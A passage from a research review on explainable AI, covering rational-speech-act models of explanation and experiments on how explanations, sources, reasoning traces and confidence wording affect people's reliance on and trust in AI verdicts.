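4. The full theory predicts people's answers better than their starting beliefs alone.
5. It also does better than a version that compares maps pixel by pixel, using raw differences.
6. It does better than a version in which support for a class does not fall steadily as the maps diverge.

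Across the images, the correlation between modelled and measured fidelity was 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. Fidelity here means how often people correctly predict the classifier's answer, so it is closer to simulatability than to faithfulness. Yang and colleagues did not preregister this analysis, and part of the agreement comes from the starting beliefs, which they measured rather than derived. The fourth hypothesis is therefore the better test of whether the theory captures the effect of the maps, and the improvement there was statistically clear.

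The first result is weaker evidence for projection than it seems. People nearly always classify easy photographs correctly, so the control group could have been projecting their own judgement or assuming that classifiers are accurate. Harder images that people often misclassify would help separate the two explanations.

How much the maps help also depends on how often the classifier errs. Overall, they improved predictions by 8 points, but the classifier was wrong on two thirds of the photographs. If it had been right nine times in ten and the other effects had stayed the same, the maps would have made predictions about 1 point worse. That estimate relies on a 3-point loss on photographs the classifier got right, which could easily be chance. Even in this experiment, the maps made predictions worse for 33 of the 89 images.

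Under Yang and colleagues' theory, the dermatologist may overlook the ruler because she never thinks of it, whereas in the rational speech act model she considers it and rules it out because the tool didn't highlight it. She would not have drawn a ruler on her own map for "malignant", so its absence doesn't make the overlay look any less like one she would draw. A caption about what the overlay omits could help in both cases, but if she hasn't thought of the ruler, the caption would have to name it or at least prompt her to look beyond the lesion. The experiment did not test this situation, because its participants were guessing a verdict they had not seen, and the dermatologist can already see the tool's verdict.

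### Training an explainer on its listener

Teneggi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Explanations with Human Communication*, used the rational speech act model to build an explainer. Their speaker is a neural network that describes an image in a few claims from a fixed list, such as "yellow belly: yes". Their listener, another network, receives only the claims and has to guess what a classifier made of the image. During training, the program ranks candidate explanations by a score:

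score = truth of the claims + weight × listener's probability for the classifier's verdict

The first term is roughly the share of claims that are true of the image, with correct negative claims counting for less. A "literal" speaker gives zero weight to helping the listener guess and aims only for true claims, while a "pragmatic" speaker gives that help a weight of 0.2. The program trains speaker and listener in turn, so each adapts to the other. This partly provides the speaker that Feng and Tan ask for, because the listener has learned how this particular speaker chooses its claims.

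The listeners recovered far more of the classifier's verdicts with pragmatic speakers than with literal ones. For 200 bird species, they recovered 53% from six claims by pragmatic speakers, compared with 13% for literal speakers. The figures were 67% and 34% for 300 categories of everyday objects, and 99% and 85% for chest X-rays with two possible verdicts. The speakers could also adapt to an audience. For the X-rays, one speaker learned to favour clinical findings for a simulated doctor, and another learned to favour lay descriptions for a simulated patient.

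A study with 40 participants tested whether the gains carried over to people. Participants looked at photographs of five bird species, then identified birds using only lists of claims and a picture guide. Pragmatic explanations improved their overall accuracy, and a version restricted to the head, colours and patterns produced the highest accuracy. For the American goldfinch, a yellow bird with black wings, participants were right 6% of the time with literal explanations, 52% with pragmatic ones and 79% with the restricted version.

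Guessing at random would have scored 20%, so the literal speaker's true claims misled people. Its list for the goldfinch covered the bill, belly, breast and eye but left out the colour yellow. Readers may have reasoned that a list would include such a striking colour if the bird had it. That would be the same kind of implicature as the dermatologist's, but the researchers did not ask readers how they had decided.

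The simulated listener predicted people's performance poorly in individual cases. It identified goldfinches from the pragmatic speaker's claims every time, while people did so only about half the time. For the Wilson's warbler, another yellow bird, the restricted version scored 36% and the unrestricted one 60%, because the restriction had removed useful claims about the bill. Each figure is based on only about 32 answers, and the researchers had chosen species on which the simulated listeners did well, so the results probably overstate how well the method works.

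A more serious problem for someone who has to act on a verdict is that the score doesn't require the claims to describe what the classifier used. A speaker trained this way could say the mole has a ragged border, which is true and makes "malignant" easy to guess, even if the classifier had relied mainly on the ruler. Teneggi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that future versions could restrict the speaker to concepts that demonstrably affect the classifier's output.

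Training the speaker and listener together also risks a problem similar to one that Jacovi and Goldberg found in text highlighting, where the choice of words could encode the verdict. The pragmatic speaker tended to give similar lists for every bird of a species. The truth term limits how far such a code can depart from what the image shows, but on the X-rays the pragmatic speaker's claims were less accurate than the literal speaker's.

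### Tact and candour

The speakers so far want only to inform, but in *Empathy in Explanation*, Collins, Chandra and colleagues (2025) studied explainers who may also want to spare someone's feelings. They recruited 125 people to play a doctor whose patient asks what caused his fatal disease, and excluded 25 who failed a comprehension quiz. The possible causes were a virus, excessive drinking in youth, or both. The patient had only days to live, so the answer could not affect later decisions about his health. Some patients were at peace with their past choices, and others were prone to regret. Participants decided which of the two causes to mention.

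About half the participants (49%) reported taking the patient's temperament into account. Collins and colleagues called these participants tactful and the rest candid. Tactful participants mentioned both factors 57% of the time, and candid participants did so 84% of the time. When an insecure patient had both the virus and a history of excessive drinking, tactful participants tended to mention only the virus.

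In Collins and colleagues' model, the doctor values an explanation for making the illness less surprising to the patient and for giving him true beliefs about both causes, but values it less if it makes him think he could have avoided the illness. When the researchers fitted the model separately to each group, tactful doctors showed a strong aversion to causing regret, but only in insecure patients. Candid doctors showed no such aversion and put more than twice as much weight as tactful doctors on leaving the patient with true beliefs. For the tactful group, the full model explained 84% of the variation in answers, and a version without regret explained 58%. When the researchers replaced alcohol with milk, which people have less reason to regret drinking, the figures were closer, at 76% and 70%.

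When a speaker may be withholding a cause out of tact, listeners can infer less from its omission. Suppose a patient thinks it equally likely that the virus acted alone or together with his drinking, and his doctor mentions only the virus. If he knows that she is always candid, he can be certain that drinking played no part. If half of all doctors would hide the role of drinking to protect him, he should be only 67% confident that it played none. Collins and colleagues do not include this reasoning in their model, but they note that a patient might become suspicious if a doctor avoids mentioning alcohol, and that the doctor might therefore have to say outright that alcohol was not to blame.

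In the experiment, people chose explanations for an imaginary patient, so it did not measure what patients infer or how AI systems behave. Collins and colleagues hope their results will help developers build AI teaching assistants that take a student's embarrassment into account. Users of such an assistant would have the same problem as the patient, since they could not tell whether it left out a mistake because the mistake was unimportant or because mentioning it might hurt them.

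### Without common ground

All the calculations above assume that speaker and listener agree on what the messages mean, which states are possible and how likely each one is. This is a fair assumption in the simple games often used in experiments with the rational speech act model, such as picking out one of three faces by mentioning its glasses. Feng and Tan regard the assumption as their framework's main weakness. People differ in their private knowledge and beliefs, and nobody can be certain that a user and an AI system share any common ground. A system can only approximate what the user knows and believes, and the error in that approximation is hard to measure.

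For the dermatologist, a mismatch could occur at any point. She may take red to mean "in favour" when the software uses it for "against". She may interpret the marked pixels as indicating a border when the method has only marked a set of pixels that happen to lie along it. She may also never have heard that classifiers respond to rulers, in which case she will not consider state 2 as a possibility, and reasoning about the speaker cannot lead her to it.

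In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) tested what people can do when they are given common ground. With help from a voice assistant, 114 people watched a grid of changing numbers from four drones and clicked on any value that became critical. One version announced every problem in full, such as "drone 3, battery low". The other used a rational speech act model to shorten alerts when it predicted that the listener would fill in the rest, so it might say only "battery low" to someone who had been told to expect trouble with drone 3.

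People usually inferred what the shortened alerts left out. Their first click after a shortened alert was correct 93% of the time, although the literal wording alone would have led to the right cell only 29% of the time. They also caught 86% of all problems, compared with 78% for those who heard full alerts. Das and colleagues caution that the two assistants also differed in which problems they announced and when, so the shorter wording may not have caused the improvement.

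Participants got the shared knowledge from a briefing before each scene, and they knew the assistant had received the same briefing. This ensured that the assistant's estimate of what they knew was accurate, whereas in ordinary use a system's estimate could be wrong. Without such a set-up, people may be less willing to infer what a message leaves unstated. Das and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Mayn, Loy and Demberg in which people interpreted the same ambiguous message less pragmatically when they believed it came from ChatGPT rather than a person, even though they rated ChatGPT's abilities highly.

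The drone operators assumed a detail was left out because they already knew it, whereas the dermatologist assumed the ruler was left out because it had no influence. Which inference is right depends on what the speaker believes the listener knows. If a clinic's training course covered rulers, an explainer that worked like the drone assistant might leave them out of its overlays to save space, and a dermatologist who had missed the course would conclude that rulers didn't matter.

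## Experiments on whether users accept a verdict

The dermatologist's inferences about the red border matter to her patient only if they change how she acts on the verdict "malignant". Researchers study whether explanations change people's decisions by giving them a series of problems, showing them an AI system's verdict on each, and counting how often they accept it with and without an explanation. An explanation that helps people judge verdicts should widen the gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong ones. If both rates rise equally, as they roughly did in the used-car experiment, the explanation has made people accept more verdicts without helping them tell right from wrong.

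### Agreement with right and wrong verdicts alike

By 2020, several experiments had reported that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its verdicts. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in nearly all of these experiments, the system alone was more accurate than people were, with or without its help. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, for example, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the system alone 87.0%, and people using the system 74.6%. People would therefore have scored higher by simply agreeing with the system more often.

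Bansal and colleagues therefore picked problems on which the system was about as accurate as the average person, so that nobody could do well just by following it. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Some saw the verdict and the system's confidence in it. Others also saw an explanation, given as highlighted words for the reviews and as a short written argument for the LSAT questions.

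On every task, people working with the system did better than either the system or people alone. Showing people the system's confidence score was enough to produce this improvement, and adding explanations did not significantly increase it. Explanations often made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

In a pilot experiment with 50 beer reviews, one group saw highlights only on the words that supported the verdict, while another also saw the words for the opposite verdict highlighted in a second colour. Highlights increased reliance on wrong verdicts, but less so when they showed both sides. If a review opened with praise and ended badly, a reader who saw only the praise highlighted could easily have stopped there. However, people were more accurate overall with the one-sided highlights. The researchers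 then tried showing both sides only when the system was unsure, but this didn't significantly improve accuracy either.

### Sources and contradictions

Chatbots usually include supporting detail in their answers, so users get explanations whether or not they ask. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied these explanations in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Such explanations give reasons to believe the answer, but may have little to do with how the model produced it. The researchers first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. The participants looked for sources to check the details, and took contradictions as a sign that the answer was unreliable.

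In a preregistered experiment, 308 people answered difficult questions with help from "Theta", a fictional model whose responses the researchers had prepared using ChatGPT and Perplexity. Each participant saw right and wrong answers, with and without explanations, and with and without clickable sources. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, as in the earlier work on classifiers. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong ones.

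Both additions made people more confident and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. This is a drawback when the answer is wrong, because a follow-up question could reveal the error. Sources also help only if they are good and people open them. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which participants rarely clicked on the links, and note that a link could also make an answer seem credible to people who never follow it.

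Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. People relied on these answers less than on wrong answers with a consistent explanation or no explanation. The contradictions arose naturally in the models' responses, so the three questions may have differed from the other nine in other ways. But if contradictions do make readers more cautious, a model that learns to avoid them without making fewer mistakes will produce mistakes that are harder to spot.

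### Reasoning traces and arguments for and against

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, May 2026) compares the kinds of explanation that users of reasoning models now see. Each participant judged an AI's answers to eight problems from an entrance exam for India's engineering colleges. Four of the answers were wrong. The participants were high school graduates who knew enough physics, chemistry and mathematics to follow an explanation, but most could not have solved the problems themselves. They received $3, plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

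The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. The second saw the full reasoning trace from DeepSeek R1, the model that produced the answer, and the third saw a summary of that trace. The other two groups saw explanations that a different model wrote afterward. One of these groups got only reasons the answer was correct, while the other got reasons for and against it.

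| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Compared with no explanation, traces raised people's acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left their acceptance of wrong answers practically unchanged. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points, and of right answers by much more. The abstract says that both traces and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers "regardless of their correctness". The results for traces don't support this claim, while those for one-sided arguments fit it better.

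The paper also reports precision, the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall, the share of right answers that people accepted. Since half of the AI's answers were right, these two figures determine how many wrong answers people accepted:

wrong answers accepted = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

For traces, recall was 76.0% and precision 57.9%, which gives about 55%. The same calculation gives about 53% with no explanation (recall 60.9%), about 58% with one-sided arguments (recall 75.0%) and about 47% with arguments for and against (recall 67.7%). These results differ slightly from the table, probably because this set of figures leaves out one person from each of four of the five groups, but the conclusion about traces is the same.

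In Palod and colleagues' table, people shown arguments for and against accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than people shown no explanation. So did people shown summaries of the trace, by smaller margins, although the paper claims that only arguments for and against had this effect. False trust, measured as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest with no explanation, at 47.3%, and ranged from 40.9% to 43.9% in the other groups.

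Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements, so by a rough calculation the difference between two groups has a margin of error of about 14 points. The 4-point rise for one-sided arguments is therefore indistinguishable from chance, and the 15-point rise for traces only just exceeds that margin.

The paper's significance tests compare every other group with the one that saw arguments for and against, so they don't compare traces or one-sided arguments with no explanation. Of the 12 comparisons on how people judged the answers, two were significant. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.7 times as high with one-sided arguments as with arguments for and against, and people who saw no explanation judged fewer answers correctly than people who saw arguments for and against. However, the paper's simpler comparison of the same pairs of groups is consistent with no difference in either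 case. Traces did not differ significantly from arguments for and against on any of these measures.

Four of the eight problems were the same for everybody, and the software drew the other four at random for each person, as a safeguard against some groups getting harder problems. Results for the four shared problems would give the cleanest comparison between formats, but the paper doesn't report them separately.

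After each judgement, people who had seen an explanation said whether it had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They found 83.0% of the one-sided arguments helpful, which a different model had written afterwards, and 56.5% of the traces, which came from the model's own output. A trace can be long and full of changes of direction, which may have been a useful warning. The published percentages imply that people who found a trace helpful accepted 55 of 62 right answers and 43 of 51 wrong ones, while those who found it unhelpful accepted 20 of 38 right answers and 11 of 49 wrong ones.

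As the abstract claims, traces that seemed helpful persuaded people almost regardless of whether the answer was right. Traces that seemed unhelpful offset this effect. But people rated the traces' helpfulness after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong.

### A test on which explanations helped

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable result in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, which returned to LSAT questions with a much newer model. Eighty science and engineering students, 20 in each of four groups, answered ten questions with help from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose the questions so that the model was right on six and wrong on four. One group saw the model's explanations, and another saw the expert explanations that Bansal and colleagues had used.

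| What people saw with the verdict | Agreed when the AI was right | Answered correctly when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

People who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations accepted more of the model's right verdicts and corrected more of its wrong ones. Of the 24-point gain in overall accuracy, 16 points came from questions the model got right and 8 from questions it got wrong. Only this group did better than the 60% they would have scored by copying every verdict. They still left more than half of the model's mistakes uncorrected.

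The overall gain is large for such small groups, and statistical tests confirmed it against each of the other three groups. The evidence on recovery is weaker, at 38 correct answers out of 80 compared with 22 for people who saw only the verdict. Cohen and colleagues report no test comparing these two groups' recovery rates, and they print the same test result for recovery as for overall accuracy, which suggests a copying error. No group worked without the AI, so the experiment cannot show whether people with explanations did better than they would have alone.

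Recovery in the LSAT study is a stricter measure than rejection in the engineering exam study. LSAT participants had to reject a wrong option and then find the right one among the others, while engineering exam participants only had to say whether the AI's answer was correct. A good explanation could therefore help LSAT participants by making the question itself easier, whichever answer the model had recommended.

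Cohen and colleagues saw no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. In one experiment, 27 students gave their own answer, then reconsidered it after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation. The AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. The explanation didn't raise it further (it was 48.8% afterward), but it did make people more confident.

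A second experiment with the puzzles split 100 students into five groups of 20. Those who worked alone were right 24.6% of the time, and the four groups with AI help scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them. People who read explanations written by a language model agreed with 84.2% of its right answers but recovered from only 16.2% of its wrong ones, the lowest rate of the four groups. That pattern looks more like the persuasion in the earlier experiments, though the differences in recovery narrowly missed significance.

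The researchers suggest that written explanations suit verbal questions better than visual ones, but they acknowledge that the tasks also differed in the model used and the quality of the explanations. The prompts differed too. For the puzzles, the researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to explain its choice of the best answer. For the LSAT, they asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on every answer choice and how it related to the argument. Participants saw this text unedited, so when the model chose the wrong answer, its comment on the correct one may have given them a reason to overrule it.

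### Whether the user can check the verdict

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023), which predates most of these results, proposed as a general rule that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the verdict. For example, checking an AI system's claim that a maze has a way through normally means solving the maze, but if the system also draws the route, anyone can check it in seconds by following the line. People can then accept the right verdicts quickly and focus on the doubtful ones, which would make the system useful even if it were less accurate than they are.

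Verification can also be partial. A drawn route that runs through a wall shows that the explanation is bad, but the maze may still have another way out. A route with the last tenth missing would still save most of the work. Fok and Weld also imagine a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the closest. They predict that drawing the shortest route to the recommended exit would help little, because the person couldn't compare it with the alternatives. Drawing the shortest route to each exit would make that comparison possible.

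Most explanations of AI verdicts don't provide this kind of check. Highlighted words in a review show what influenced the classifier, but the reader still has to read the rest to find out whether the review was positive. Similarly, a red border on the mole doesn't verify "malignant" the way a biopsy would. Even if the overlay highlighted the ruler, the mole might still be malignant, so the dermatologist would have to make the diagnosis from scratch.

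To support the rule, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation allowed verification. In all five cases where it did, people and AI together performed better than either alone. Of the 24 where it didn't, 21 showed no such advantage, and in the other three people did as well without explanations. However, Fok and Weld could already see the published results when they classified the experiments, and whether an explanation "allows verification" is often a matter of opinion.

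The rule fits the experiment with Theta well. A link to a good source lets people check a fact, and sources were the addition that raised reliance on right answers and lowered it on wrong ones. Like the route through the wall, a contradiction shows that something in the response is false but can't confirm that an answer is right.

It can also explain much of the conflict between the engineering exam and the LSAT. Fok and Weld say that checking a verdict takes some knowledge of the task. Palod and colleagues chose people who lacked the knowledge to check answers to the exam problems, whereas an LSAT question mainly requires careful reading and reasoning. ChatGPT-5's comments on every option also resemble the routes to all three exits, while the written explanations for the visual puzzles resemble a single route because they covered only the recommended choice.

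Other results fit the rule less well. Fok and Weld had judged that the written LSAT explanations used by Bansal and colleagues did not let users verify the answer. Consistent with this, the expert-written ones helped only slightly when Cohen and colleagues reused them. But ChatGPT-5's explanations helped a great deal with the same kind of question. The rule can account for this only if those explanations were much easier to check, which nobody measured.

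The exam study raises a similar difficulty, because the rule can accommodate either a gain from explanations or no gain, so neither result tests it. Among people who said they could not solve a problem, 46.7% of judgements were correct with no explanation, 58.9% with a reasoning trace and 56.7% with arguments for and against. On a strict reading of the rule, people who lack the knowledge to check an answer should gain nothing. But following a worked solution may be much easier than producing one, as with the maze, in which case the rule predicts the gain.

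The arguments against an answer were a weak check on it. For one problem, where the AI had correctly evaluated an integral, the list included misapplying a symmetry property and forgetting to halve the result as possible mistakes, with no indication of whether the AI had made either. Such a list might still help people who know roughly how to solve the problem by showing them where to look. People who said they might solve the problem given more time did gain the most from arguments for and against, with correct judgements rising from 47.4% to 64.0%. Those who said they already knew the answer did worse with both sides than with no explanation (61.5% compared with 80.0%), but the 61.5% is based on very few answers.

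Some evidence therefore suggests that showing both sides reduces overreliance, but the evidence that it improves decisions overall is mixed. Showing both sides slightly lowered accuracy compared with one-sided highlights in the beer review pilot, and raised it by only about two points compared with one-sided arguments in the exam study. The LSAT result is much stronger, but no group in that experiment read only ChatGPT-5's explanation of its chosen option. A direct test would give two groups the same questions and verdicts, explaining one option to the first group and all options to the second. It would also need to measure separately how easily people could check each explanation.

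If the rule is correct, an explanation's faithfulness matters less for a single decision than most researchers have assumed. A valid route proves that the maze can be solved, even if the software reached its verdict by another method. Fok and Weld limit this claim to isolated decisions and accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what a system can do.

### Good decisions with bad outcomes

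All of these experiments count accepting a wrong verdict as a mistake, even if the person had no way of knowing it was wrong. Fok and Weld object to this scoring. They describe two identical loan applications that get the same recommendation. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Under this scoring, the loan officer should have followed the recommendation in one case and ignored it in the other, though she could not have told them apart.

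They suggest grading the strategy instead. Reliance is then appropriate if the person accepts a verdict whenever the system is more likely than she is to be right, given what she knows at the time. On the visual puzzles, people working alone got about a quarter right and the AI got 60%, so anyone who couldn't check the answers should have accepted every one. The usual scoring would count four in ten of those decisions as overreliance. But a person who accepted every answer would have scored 60%, almost the same as the best group with AI help, which scored 60.5%.

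People can rely on a system appropriately and still make poor decisions. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, sorting pictures into a thousand categories with a system that is right 10% of the time. Both rely on it equally well, because they can always tell when it is right and otherwise work out the answer themselves. Working alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%, so with the system they score 82% and 55%.

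Grading the strategy works only if the person has a reasonable idea of how accurate she and the system are. Suppose she would get 70% of a set of problems right alone, and the system gets 60% right. If she believes it is right 90% of the time, she will accept its verdicts whenever she can't check them, and do worse than if she had ignored it.

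## Experiments on how reliable the system seems

A user who can't check a verdict must rely on how often she thinks the system is right. Explanations may distort this belief even when they don't change how often users accept the system's verdicts. Researchers measure the belief by asking people to estimate the system's accuracy as a percentage, to say how likely a particular answer is to be right, or to rate their agreement with a statement about trust. Only the first two produce numbers that researchers can compare with the system's actual performance.

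### Sensible and senseless reasons for the same verdicts

In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed 60 students the verdicts of a program that supposedly told cats from dogs. The program was simulated, so the researchers could set its accuracy at 95% for some students and 70% for the others.

Some students saw only the verdicts. Others also saw red boxes on each picture, marking what the program had supposedly used. "Strong" explanations marked the features that people would point to, such as eyes, ears and paws. "Weak" ones marked the background or a featureless patch of fur. The researchers drew all the boxes by hand and tested them on 14 people. They then revised or dropped any boxes that too few of these people rated as intended.

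Each student reviewed 40 pictures of cats and dogs, which are easy to tell apart, so the students could spot all the program's mistakes. They then looked at 50 new pictures, without verdicts or boxes, and predicted whether the program would classify each one correctly. The first measure of perceived reliability was the share they expected it to get right. The second was their direct estimate of its accuracy as a percentage.

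Weak explanations lowered both measures. When making predictions, students who had seen weak explanations expected significantly more failures than students who had seen strong ones or none, and the type of explanation accounted for about 29% of the variation in error. For the direct estimate, the type of explanation accounted for 13% of the variation, and the weak group's estimates were significantly lower than those of the group without explanations but not those of the strong group. Strong explanations did not raise either measure above the level with no explanation.

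Students also tended to overestimate the accuracy of the 70% program and underestimate that of the 95% one. This could be reasonable, because 40 pictures are a small sample. Suppose a student had expected an accuracy of 85% and gave that expectation as much weight as ten pictures. She should estimate (8.5 + 38) ÷ 50, or 93%, after seeing 38 right verdicts out of 40, and 73% after seeing 28. The effect of the weak explanations is harder to justify, at least for the predictions, because the new pictures came from the same collection as the old ones.

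Nourani and colleagues note that a weak explanation may still describe the model accurately. For example, a map highlighting the ruler beside a mole is accurate if the model relied on the ruler. If the study's result holds for real products, developers have a poor incentive, because showing sensible reasons would not improve the system's reputation, but showing odd ones would damage it, even if they were accurate.

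In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020), 90 participants looked at a photograph and a question about it, such as what a man was doing, and predicted whether an AI system would answer correctly. Five of the six groups also saw explanations, such as a map of the areas the system had weighted most heavily. Participants saw the answer only after making their prediction.

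Explanations clearly improved people's predictions only when the system was about to be wrong. Even then, people who rated an explanation as more helpful tended to predict worse, whereas higher ratings went with better predictions when the system was about to be right. People may have taken a sensible-looking explanation as a sign that the answer was right and a strange one as a sign that it was wrong. That rule fails when a wrong answer comes with a sensible-looking explanation.

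### Confidence in a chatbot's answers

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, which users rarely see. Researchers can use these probabilities to measure the model's confidence in an answer. For a multiple-choice question, they can read off how strongly the model favoured option C over A, B and D. For a question without options, they can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read off the probability of "true". In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used two measures to compare the model's confidence with the confidence of people who read only its explanation.

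The first, expected calibration error, compares stated confidence with actual accuracy. It sorts the answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

calibration error = Σₘ (*n*ₘ ÷ *N*) · |average confidenceₘ − share rightₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of answers in group *m*, and *N* is the total. Suppose a user is 90% confident in 60 answers, of which 36 are right, and 50% confident in 40 others, of which 20 are right. The gaps are 0.3 and 0, so her calibration error is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.18.

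The second measure, the area under the curve (AUC), shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the share of all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer got the higher confidence. Guessing gives about 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A user can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, if a system is right 60% of the time and she is 60% confident in every answer, she is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence doesn't help her tell which answers are wrong.

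In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 of the models' answers with their ordinary explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, a test that covers subjects from school physics to professional exams, and most participants lacked the knowledge to answer them alone. The table shows the AUC.

| Questions and model | Model's confidence | Users' confidence |
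|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| Multiple choice, PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| Trivia, GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Given one right and one wrong answer, the model's confidence was higher for the right one about three times in four, and users' confidence was higher for it about six times in ten. Users were also less well calibrated than the models, and on the multiple-choice questions this was mostly because they were overconfident. Users who thought they knew the subject did no better. With GPT-3.5, the calibration error was 0.29 both for people who expected to score above half on a topic and for those who didn't.

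Some of the overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many on which the models' confidence was low, and GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its set right. People who expected its usual performance would have been overconfident regardless of the explanations. This can't explain the low AUC, which depends only on how people ranked the answers.

A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the explanations. The researchers told the models to sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure, and to write a long explanation, a short one or only a statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". People's confidence closely tracked how sure the model sounded. Long explanations (medians of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) also produced more confidence than short ones (24 to 34 words), and short ones produced more than the bare statement.

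The extra text did not help people spot errors. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, and the statistical test moderately favoured no difference. The long explanations also gave reasons, which the bare statement did not, but these reasons made people more confident without making them better at spotting errors. In the later experiment with the fictional model Theta, Kim and colleagues also found that explanations raised confidence.

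Steyvers and colleagues then reanalyzed their second experiment to see what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They kept only the ratings where it happened to match, such as "I am not sure" on an answer the model had given a low probability. In these ratings, users' calibration and discrimination were both closer to the model's than with ordinary explanations. People who saw matched wording every time might do better still, because they could learn that the wording reflected the model's confidence, which it often didn't in this experiment.

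Matching the wording did not improve people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model's answer was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is of limited use to people who have no better one, although outside an experiment they could look it up or ask someone.

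Matching the wording to the model's internal confidence would make "I am not sure" accurate, but the model could still produce the reason that follows just to fit the instruction. One question asked what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity, but when told to sound unsure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible for carts that are stuck together.

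### Trust in charts with added text

Explanations such as SHAP charts are hard for most people to read, so some developers have a language model describe them in words. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tested whether adding these descriptions changes how people feel about the system. They showed 128 people seven charts or maps, including examples of SHAP and LIME, from settings such as credit risk, heart attacks and faulty circuit boards. Everyone saw all seven twice, once without text and once with text by GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that can read images. Half saw the versions with text first.

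After each one, participants rated two statements from 1 to 5, one about understanding how the model works and one about trusting its prediction. With the text, average understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 and average trust from 3.76 to 4.01. After adjusting for order and setting, the gains were 0.35 and 0.26 points. Both ratings rose in all seven settings, although in one of them the gain in trust could have been due to chance. Ratings rose most among people who seldom used explanation tools.

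The researchers prompted GPT-5.6 Sol to include any relevant improvements in accuracy as well as a guide to the chart. Its text on the circuit board included a test result in which such maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. A participant who trusted the prediction more after reading this might have been responding to that result, whether or not she understood the map any better.

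Many participants may not have read that far. The circuit board text runs to about 200 words, yet the median time on its page was 14.8 seconds, including the time spent on the ratings, compared with 16.0 seconds without the text. Understanding still rose most in this setting, by 0.53 points. In an earlier sample of 63 people, with text by GPT-4o, the median time per page roughly doubled from 21 to 41 seconds, but the gains were only slightly larger, at 0.43 points for understanding and 0.30 for trust. The presence of a confident-looking block of text may therefore have contributed to the gains, much as length did in the work of Steyvers and colleagues.

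Truss and colleagues also used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one effect runs through another. They calculated how far each person's average ratings rose with the text:

1. Understanding rose by 0.351 points on average, and trust by 0.255.
2. People whose understanding rose more also tended to gain more trust, by 0.682 points for each extra point of understanding.
3. Multiplying 0.351 by 0.682 gives 0.239, the part of the gain in trust that runs through understanding.
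4. The remaining 0.016 is too small to distinguish from zero.

In this analysis, understanding accounts for about 94% of the added trust. But the experiment varied only the text, and people rated understanding and trust together. People who found the text impressive might have rated both higher, or trusting the prediction might have made them feel that they understood the model. Either could produce the same numbers, and Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis doesn't establish a cause.

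The design also can't show that the added trust was deserved. The researchers didn't test whether participants had understood the charts, and they accept that the text might have created only an illusion of understanding. The predictions were the same with and without the text, so it didn't make them more accurate. More trust would be an improvement only if people had trusted the models too little before, and we can't tell that from a rating of 3.76 out of 5, because the rating doesn't correspond to any level of accuracy. A design with both good and poor models could have tested this, since deserved trust should rise for the good ones and fall for the poor ones. Other experiments have varied whether the explanation is true.

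### When an explanation is evidence of reliability

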